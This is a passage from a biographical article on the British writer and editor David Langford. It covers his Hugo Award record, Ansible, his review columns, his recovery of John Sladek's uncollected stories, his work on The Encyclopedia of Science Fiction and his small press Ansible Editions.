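| Best Fan Writer | 21 | 1985, 1987, 1989–2007 |
| Best Fanzine, for *Ansible* | 5 | 1987, 1995, 1996, 1999, 2002 |
| Best Semiprozine, for *Ansible* | 1 | 2005 |
| Best Short Story, for "Different Kinds of Darkness" | 1 | 2001 |
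| Best Related Work, for *The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction* (shared) | 1 | 2012 |
| Total | 29 | |

Worldcon members vote for the Hugos in two rounds. They first nominate their favourites, and those with the most nominations become the finalists. Members then rank the finalists. If nobody has a majority of first choices, the administrators eliminate the finalist in last place and transfer those ballots to the voters' next choices, repeating this until somebody wins. The fan categories usually attract fewer voters than the fiction categories. In 2007, according to the World Science Fiction Society's *The Hugo Awards 2007* (2007), 471 people voted for best novel, 321 for best fan writer and 242 for best fanzine.

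When *Locus* asked for the secret of his success, Langford credited his deafness, because the gossip he misheard was funnier than the real thing. He then said, more seriously, that he tried to mix news with entertainment. It must also have helped that the fan writer award goes to a person, who can win again just by continuing to write, whereas a novelist needs a new book. Langford was also sending voters *Ansible* free every month. That can't be the whole explanation, because he won in 1989, 1990 and 1991, the first three years of his long run, while *Ansible* was suspended.

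After *Ansible* won the fanzine Hugo in 2002, Langford moved it out of that category by declaring it a semiprozine, the Hugo term for a magazine between amateur and professional. It qualified on its circulation. He says he did this to protect himself "against any more victories", since he would now be competing with *Locus* and *Interzone*. *Locus* had won the semiprozine award every year since 1996, but *Ansible* beat it in 2005.

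### The end of the run

Langford never withdrew from consideration for the fan writer award. In 2003 he reported his own win in *Ansible*, commenting, "Has the man no shame?" His winning run nearly ended in 2007, when he beat the American novelist John Scalzi, author of the popular blog *Whatever*, by a single vote. Scalzi won in 2008. He started with 190 first-place votes and had a majority after only a couple of eliminations, according to *2008 Hugo Voting Stats Online* (2008) in Mike Glyer's long-running fan newsletter, File 770.

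The OF Blog (2008) was at first surprised that Scalzi won, then decided that it shouldn't have been, since authors were now eligible for their blogs and Scalzi's was very popular. The blog's popularity was probably the reason he won, because he had also been eligible the year before and lost.

In *Yesterday's Man* (2008), Langford admitted that losing was "something of a relief". He compared himself to the characters in Tom Stoppard's *Rosencrantz and Guildenstern Are Dead* who toss a coin that comes up heads 85 times in a row, until one of them starts to worry about the universe. His own run of 19 wins was shorter but still alarmed him, since he had a year to brood between wins.

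Scalzi asked people to vote for someone else next time. He told File 770 (2009) that he had spent much of the next nominating season urging his readers to nominate newer names. He was not on the 2009 ballot. Cheryl Morgan won that year, and Langford was a finalist for the last time.

Some accounts give 2010 as the end of Langford's unbroken run of fan writer nominations, but they also give its length as 31 years, which fits only 1979 to 2009. The confusion may come from *Ansible*, which was a semiprozine finalist in 2010.

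Fans grumbled about the category, though usually not about Langford. One reader, commenting on the 2008 results at Vector (2008), the site of the British Science Fiction Association's journal, loved *Ansible* and rated Langford highly, but thought Scalzi deserved to win and hoped the result "opens the field a bit". Others complained that the "usual suspects" kept appearing on the ballot. Morgan replied in Spontaneous Derivation's *2008 Hugo Awards Countdown* (2008) that she hadn't always belonged to the in-crowd and that her first nominations had caused "a huge upset".

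The complaint has some force, since no one else won the award for nineteen years. Several other repeat winners stood aside. File 770's *Nerds of a Feather Recuses Itself from the 2022 Hugos* reports that the artist Frank Wu withdrew for 2008 after winning three of the previous four fan artist awards, and that Glyer withdrew *File 770* three times before taking it out of contention permanently in 2018. Langford did something similar for *Ansible* but not for himself. Still, the voters could have ended the run in any year by ranking somebody else first, and eventually they did.

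### Is it a record?

Some sources say Langford has won more Hugos than anyone else, while others say he shares the record with Charles N. Brown, the founder of *Locus*, who died in 2009. The Science Fiction Awards Database's *Hugo Awards Tallies* says the two are tied at 29, but the ranking further down the same page lists Brown with 25 and omits Langford.

Langford and Charles N. Brown are tied at 29 wins each. The Science Fiction Awards Database's *Charles N. Brown* lists 29 wins, all for *Locus*. Brown shared four of them with Dena Brown as co-editor, and the figure of 25 probably leaves those out. He shared another five with other co-editors. Langford shared only one of his 29, for the encyclopedia, so he has the better claim to the most solo wins.

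Fancyclopedia also calls his 21 fan writer awards a record for any category. This is another tie, because Brown has won best semiprozine 21 times. Langford does lead Brown, by 33 to 29, in the Science Fiction Awards Database's tally of all the major awards in the field. The artist Michael Whelan also has 33.

Langford has joked that he could claim another 0.08 of a Hugo, enough to break the tie, for his share of *The Encyclopedia of Fantasy*, which won in 1998.

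## Criticism, The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction and the small press

Langford reviewed science fiction long before he edited an encyclopedia of it. Between 1983 and 1988 he wrote 68 columns called "Critical Mass" for *White Dwarf*, a British magazine about role-playing games. He then wrote 17 for another games magazine, *GM*, and 15 for *GMI*, which folded in 1991 before printing his next column. *The Complete Critical Assembly* (2001) collects all 101 columns, including the unprinted one.

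His column in *SFX*, a magazine that also covers film and television, lasted much longer, from 1995 to 2016. His 200th column appeared in the 200th issue in August 2010, but by then he was missing two back issues. In his *2010 Log* (2010), an online diary, he explains that the magazine had no system for sending contributors free copies, so the staff listed him as an advertiser. Every year or so somebody noticed that he never bought an advertisement and took him off the list.

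*New and Ongoing*, Langford's list of his books, gives *The SEX Column* (2005), *Starcombing* (2009) and *All Good Things* (2017) as the main *SFX* collections. *Up Through an Empty House of Stars* (2003) collects a hundred other reviews and essays. File 770 reports that the novelist Adam Roberts, reviewing that book, said he nodded in agreement 84 times, shook his head five times and laughed out loud 44 times. Roberts sends sentences to Thog and writes for the encyclopedia, so he isn't a neutral judge. Still, he agreed with Langford nearly twice as often as he laughed, whereas most people praise only the jokes.

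Langford's best-known attack, an essay on the bestsellers of the early 1980s, opens *The Silence of the Langford* (1996). Sauve's review, *The Silence of the Langford, David Langford*, calls it a "sharp literary disembowelment" of books by authors from Asimov to L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of Scientology. Langford himself calls the essay a rant and Hubbard's *Battlefield Earth* "execrable". He usually takes a plot seriously and follows it until it stops making sense. One reader, in *Hilarious and devastating SF parodies*, admires how he exposes enormous plot holes and absurdly convenient rescues in language that people can understand.

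He also covered *Battlefield Earth* as a reporter. According to Langford, St Martin's Press dropped the novel in America despite its supposedly huge sales, and New English Library cancelled the British edition after sending proofs to reviewers. He reported the British cancellation in *Ansible* as mildly interesting publishing news, and was surprised by how many people took the report as proof of prejudice. He did consider Hubbard an "essentially minor author", but the cancellation was news regardless of his opinion.

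### The uncollected John Sladek

*Battlefield Earth* was an easy target, but Langford did more difficult work for John Sladek, an American satirist he loved. Sladek spent most of his writing life in Britain and died in March 2000, aged 62. In an *Interzone* column after Sladek's death, Langford praised him for using robots and questions about consciousness to mirror human folly, in prose full of anagrams, ciphers and mathematical games. He thought Sladek's collected stories would stand comparison with Philip K. Dick's.

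Mainstream publishers lost interest in a complete edition, so the small press Big Engine asked Langford to edit Sladek's uncollected stories. In his 2001 essay *Maps of Minnesota*, Langford says he expected about seven, apart from collaborations. Sladek's widow then sent a list her husband had made when he knew he was dying, which included ten stories Langford had never heard of.

Some of Sladek's notes were vague or wrong. He had dated four very short stories in *Titbits*, a tabloid weekly, to "1969/72?", so Langford spent a day at the British Newspaper Library looking through all four years of issues and found nothing. Priest, who was Sladek's agent, then remembered that the magazine had started running science fiction in 1967. On a second visit Langford found six stories, all from 1968, three of them under a pseudonym.

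Another story had appeared in 1974 in the programme for a London play, "possibly at the Haymarket Theatre". Several theatre archives told Langford that they couldn't search without the name of the play, but one found the story in a programme from the Phoenix. A week later somebody else sent him an identical copy from the Piccadilly; the programmes' printer had used the story more than once. A friend in Oxford found a third missing item, from the pornographic magazine *Men Only*, in the restricted stacks of the Bodleian Library.

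The oddest find was *The Lost Nose*, a handmade book in which the reader chooses the route a man called Fred takes to look for his nose. Sladek had made it for a girlfriend, and a London bookshop wanted £550 for the only copy. Langford bought a digital camera on the way to the shop and photographed every page, but some of the pictures were blurred, so he went back two weeks later to do it again. He then hinted heavily in *Ansible* that someone should buy the book, until the Science Fiction Foundation, a British research charity, bought it for its collection at Liverpool University.

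*Maps: The Uncollected John Sladek* (2002) contains 21 solo stories, 14 poems and playlets, eight pseudonymous stories and 11 collaborations with the novelist Thomas M. Disch. Langford made very few changes to the texts and disclosed those he made. In one *Titbits* story, a murderer arrives at 10.15pm, spends eight paragraphs climbing and hauling to set a trap, and then sees that it is still 10.15pm. Langford changed this and said so in a note. He also compared a manuscript with the version published in a men's magazine and found that the magazine's editor had cut the beginning and the end.

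Langford aimed for completeness, so the book includes some weak stories. Disch, who supported the project, called some of the early work "turd-rate", and Langford admits that he buried the *Titbits* stories deep in the book. But readers can skip the weak stories, and without Langford's search several of the good ones would still be in boxes of old theatre programmes. His introduction won a British Science Fiction Association award in 2003.

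### From proofreader to editor

The Australian critic Peter Nicholls conceived *The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction* (SFE) in the mid-1970s and edited the first edition with the Canadian critic John Clute as associate editor. Their publisher planned to launch it at the 1979 Worldcon in Brighton, where Langford brought out the first *Ansible*. According to *Encyclopedia of Madness*, a column Langford wrote for *SFX* in about 2006, the book was late and eager buyers could only look at one set of proofs.

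Langford's first job for the SFE was a failure. The publisher, Granada, had kept the whole text on eight-inch floppy disks, and when Clute and Nicholls planned a second edition, Langford volunteered to find a machine that could read them. Plenty of firms could read ordinary eight-inch disks, but none could read the format used by a scrapped typesetting machine. Typists had to retype all 730,000 words. In 2010 he was still finding their mistakes, including one that credited an entry to "JP" instead of "JB", the film critic John Brosnan.

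Around 1992 he offered to proofread the 1.3-million-word second edition and sent the editors 25,000 words of queries. When the book appeared in 1993, he was delighted to find a couple of credits for passages they had taken from his notes.

Langford had a much larger part in its companion, *The Encyclopedia of Fantasy* (1997), edited by Clute and John Grant. He was one of four contributing editors and wrote 80,000 words. According to the SFE's news item *Another Milestone* (2012), the book has almost 1.2 million words, so his share was about 0.07, slightly less than the 0.08 of its Hugo that he joked about owning. The book introduced many new terms, such as "polder" for an enclave that has to defend itself against the world outside. In *Encyclopedia of Fantasy, The*, Langford regrets the definition of "rationalized fantasy", which the editors had used both for stories that explain the ghost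 away and for stories in which real magic obeys strict laws. He now thinks they should have called the second kind "hard fantasy".

The American publisher Grolier put the SFE on CD-ROM in 1995, and Langford loathed it. Readers had to read the text in a small window that they couldn't enlarge. Accents had disappeared, and many links went to the wrong place or nowhere. Langford noticed that the long article on nuclear power stopped after a paragraph and a half at "E=mc", because the software couldn't handle the superscript 2. He wrote his own program to make the disc usable, and says this was one reason the editors asked him to join them for the third edition.

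That edition started from the faulty CD-ROM text. The SFE's *Introduction to the Online Edition* credits Langford with most of the repairs: he restored lost passages and accents, mended links and inserted published corrections. He had expected to deliver the edition in 2007. It went online unfinished in October 2011 because the SFE's new publisher, Gollancz, wanted it for the firm's fiftieth anniversary. The encyclopedia won him his most recent Hugo the following year.

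### How the SFE works

The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction (SFE) has grown much larger without the space limits of a printed book. These figures come from its *Statistics*, which Langford updated on 23 November 2026.

| Edition | Entries | Words | Internal links |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First, 1979 | 3,574 | about 730,000 | not counted |
| Second, 1993 | 6,571 | 1,311,108 | 41,712 |
| CD-ROM, 1995 | 6,732 | 1,378,261 | 43,302 |
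| Online launch, October 2011 | 12,230 | 3,222,920 | 113,492 |
| Online, November 2026 | 21,336 | 7,863,827 | 282,849 |

About a quarter of the encyclopedia's current entries are only cross-references, such as one from a pseudonym to the author's real name. The other 16,142 cover authors, films, magazines, countries and themes. The text is six times as long as the 1993 book, and the editors have more or less ruled out printing it again.

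Langford keeps the master text, which changes constantly and is usually ahead of the public site. The SFE's *Contributor Guidelines* tell anyone planning a major revision to ask him for a clean copy. That person then "holds the baton" and can edit freely, while people making smaller changes have to mark each one for him. Contributors put curly brackets around the names and subjects they want to link, and software creates the links. Langford copyedits the results and keeps a list of links to entries that somebody promised but never wrote.

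Author entries end with a Checklist, a bibliography that gives each book's publisher, place and date of publication, any revisions or changes of title, and the cover artist. Clute writes most of the Checklists. The guidelines illustrate the format with an invented hack, Fred X Bloggs, author of *Sex Pirates of the Blood Asteroid*. They credit the bibliography of Bloggs to Phil Stephensen-Payne, a real bibliographer who helped Langford with *Maps*.

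Unlike Wikipedia, the SFE welcomes original research and opinion. Contributors initial their entries, and anyone who substantially rewrites an entry adds another set of initials. Each entry shows the date of its latest revision, and readers can look up earlier versions. When Lit Hub's *The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction is the Best Place on the Internet* appeared in 2018, the Asimov entry had 87 versions. The article describes changes to the Le Guin entry, which had quoted an old complaint of Clute's about her "fatal lack of risk" and included a question about whether self-confidence was really a flaw. Two days after she died, a new version omitted the question and added praise for her lifelong rethinking of her own certainties, but the editors kept Clute's complaint.

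They revise the site at least once most weeks, usually on a Monday. On 2 November 2026 they changed 51 entries, according to the SFE's *Recently Updated Critic Entries* page (2026).

### Who deserves the credit

Nicholls invented the SFE, ran the first edition and shared the second with Clute. He wrote much less for the third and died in 2018, but his 461,000 words still make him the fourth most prolific contributor. Clute is first with about 3.19 million, two-fifths of the whole, and Langford is second with 944,000. Langford had 709,000 in February 2022, so he has added roughly 50,000 words a year since, while also editing. He mostly writes about themes, terminology and awards.

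Word counts understate the work of people whose main job is not writing. Graham Sleight, the managing editor, dealt with Gollancz, the web designers and the money, and wrote only a few entries. Roger Robinson maintains the bibliographical data and has uploaded most of the cover pictures. The figures also leave out Langford's editing. According to the statistics page, which Langford wrote and Clute has had plenty of time to dispute, Clute wants readers to know that Langford shapes many of Clute's entries so heavily that they are "in effect co-creations".

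The partnership with Gollancz ended amicably in October 2021. The editors moved the SFE to a new site that looked almost the same and called it the fourth edition, though the SFE's entry on itself says the distinction doesn't matter much. The editors' company and Langford's small press, Ansible Editions, published it jointly until the editors wound up the company in 2024. Ansible Editions is now the sole publisher. Access is free, and the SFE's *Frequently Asked Questions* say it will stay free as long as enough readers donate. The SFE depends on Langford, who is 73, for its master text, its publisher and a good deal of its prose.

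### The old man and the crank

In March 2026 the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers Association (SFWA) announced that Langford would receive its Kate Wilhelm Solstice Award, which honours people who have done a great deal for the science fiction and fantasy community. Clute had won it in 2012. SFWA (2026) gave Langford's work on the SFE as the main reason. SFWA's president, Kate Ristau, said that Langford, who writes the encyclopedia's entries on terminology, had "literally helped to define" the field. The announcement also praised *Ansible*, his humour and his many years of service as fan, historian and publisher.

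Langford couldn't attend the ceremony in Chicago on 6 June, so he sent a speech, which the SFE printed in *Awards Season 2026 [2]* (2026). He described a perpetual motion machine that drew crowds in New York in 1813. An engineer noticed that its wheel turned a little jerkily, pulled away some of the woodwork and found a belt running to a back attic, where an old man with a long beard was turning a crank. Langford called himself "the cranky old guy in the back room" of the SFE, said he was thrilled that somebody had exposed him, and thanked Clute for putting up with the jerks.

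The machine was real and belonged to Charles Redheffer, and the engineer was Robert Fulton, the steamboat builder. Langford's comparison is modest, since the man in the attic only supplied the power, while Langford has also written an eighth of the encyclopedia.

### Ansible Editions

Langford and Priest started the press as Ansible E-ditions, to sell ebooks of science fiction too odd or unfashionable for big publishers. They began with Sladek and David I. Masson, a British writer who produced very few stories. Fancyclopedia's *Ansible Editions* dates the start to 2003, but Langford's diary implies that they gave up on ebooks that same year, so they either began earlier or stopped within a year. They and their customers preferred paper, so they switched to print on demand, in which the printer makes each copy only when somebody orders it. The American firm Wildside Press published these editions.

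By 2010 Langford and Priest did not want to publish any more titles. Langford changed his mind two years later for the book reviews that the American novelist Algis Budrys wrote for *The Magazine of Fantasy and Science Fiction* from 1975 to 1993, which nobody had collected in Budrys's lifetime. Priest stepped down, and Langford edited the columns in three volumes with Greg Pickersgill, another British fan. They changed the press's name from Ansible E-ditions to Ansible Editions because, according to its *Who are we?* (2012), the press had long been better at printed books than at ebooks.

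Langford then edited Budrys's longer essays as *Beyond the Outposts* (2020). The literary agency Zeno says that only a small part of the book had appeared in an earlier, very scarce collection, and that most of the rest had never been in a book. In *Paul Di Filippo Reviews Beyond the Outposts* (2020), Di Filippo praised the "yeoman work" of Langford's "one-man operation" in saving such writing. Langford has also published the collected reviews of Nicholls, rare essays by Brian Aldiss, and *Puff Love*, the last novel Sladek wrote.

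The fan histories are probably the more important rescue, because professional magazines usually survive in libraries, while fans made only a few copies of their fanzines and posted them to friends. In 2016 Ansible Editions published the first book edition of *Then*, Rob Hansen's history of British fandom from 1930 to 1980. Langford has also compiled the complete run of *Checkpoint*, the newsletter that *Ansible* replaced, and 150,000 words by Vince Clarke, who wrote for fanzines for fifty years. Langford maintains the TransAtlantic Fan Fund's website, which offers many of these ebooks free. The fund's library has 84 Ansible Editions titles.

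### Reading for Pratchett

Langford says he hates reading long texts on a screen unless somebody pays him very well, and gives his editorial work for Terry Pratchett as an example. He was a beta reader for many of the Discworld novels, reading them before publication and telling Pratchett what needed fixing. The two were friends, and Pratchett's introduction helped bring *The Leaky Establishment* back into print. Langford also wrote two Discworld quizbooks, *The Unseen University Challenge* (1996) and *The Wyrdest Link* (2002).

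In November 2010 Langford confirmed in his diary that the motto on Pratchett's coat of arms, *Noli timere messorem*, meant "Don't fear the reaper". He added that it had long been the motto of Death's family in the books, in much worse Latin.
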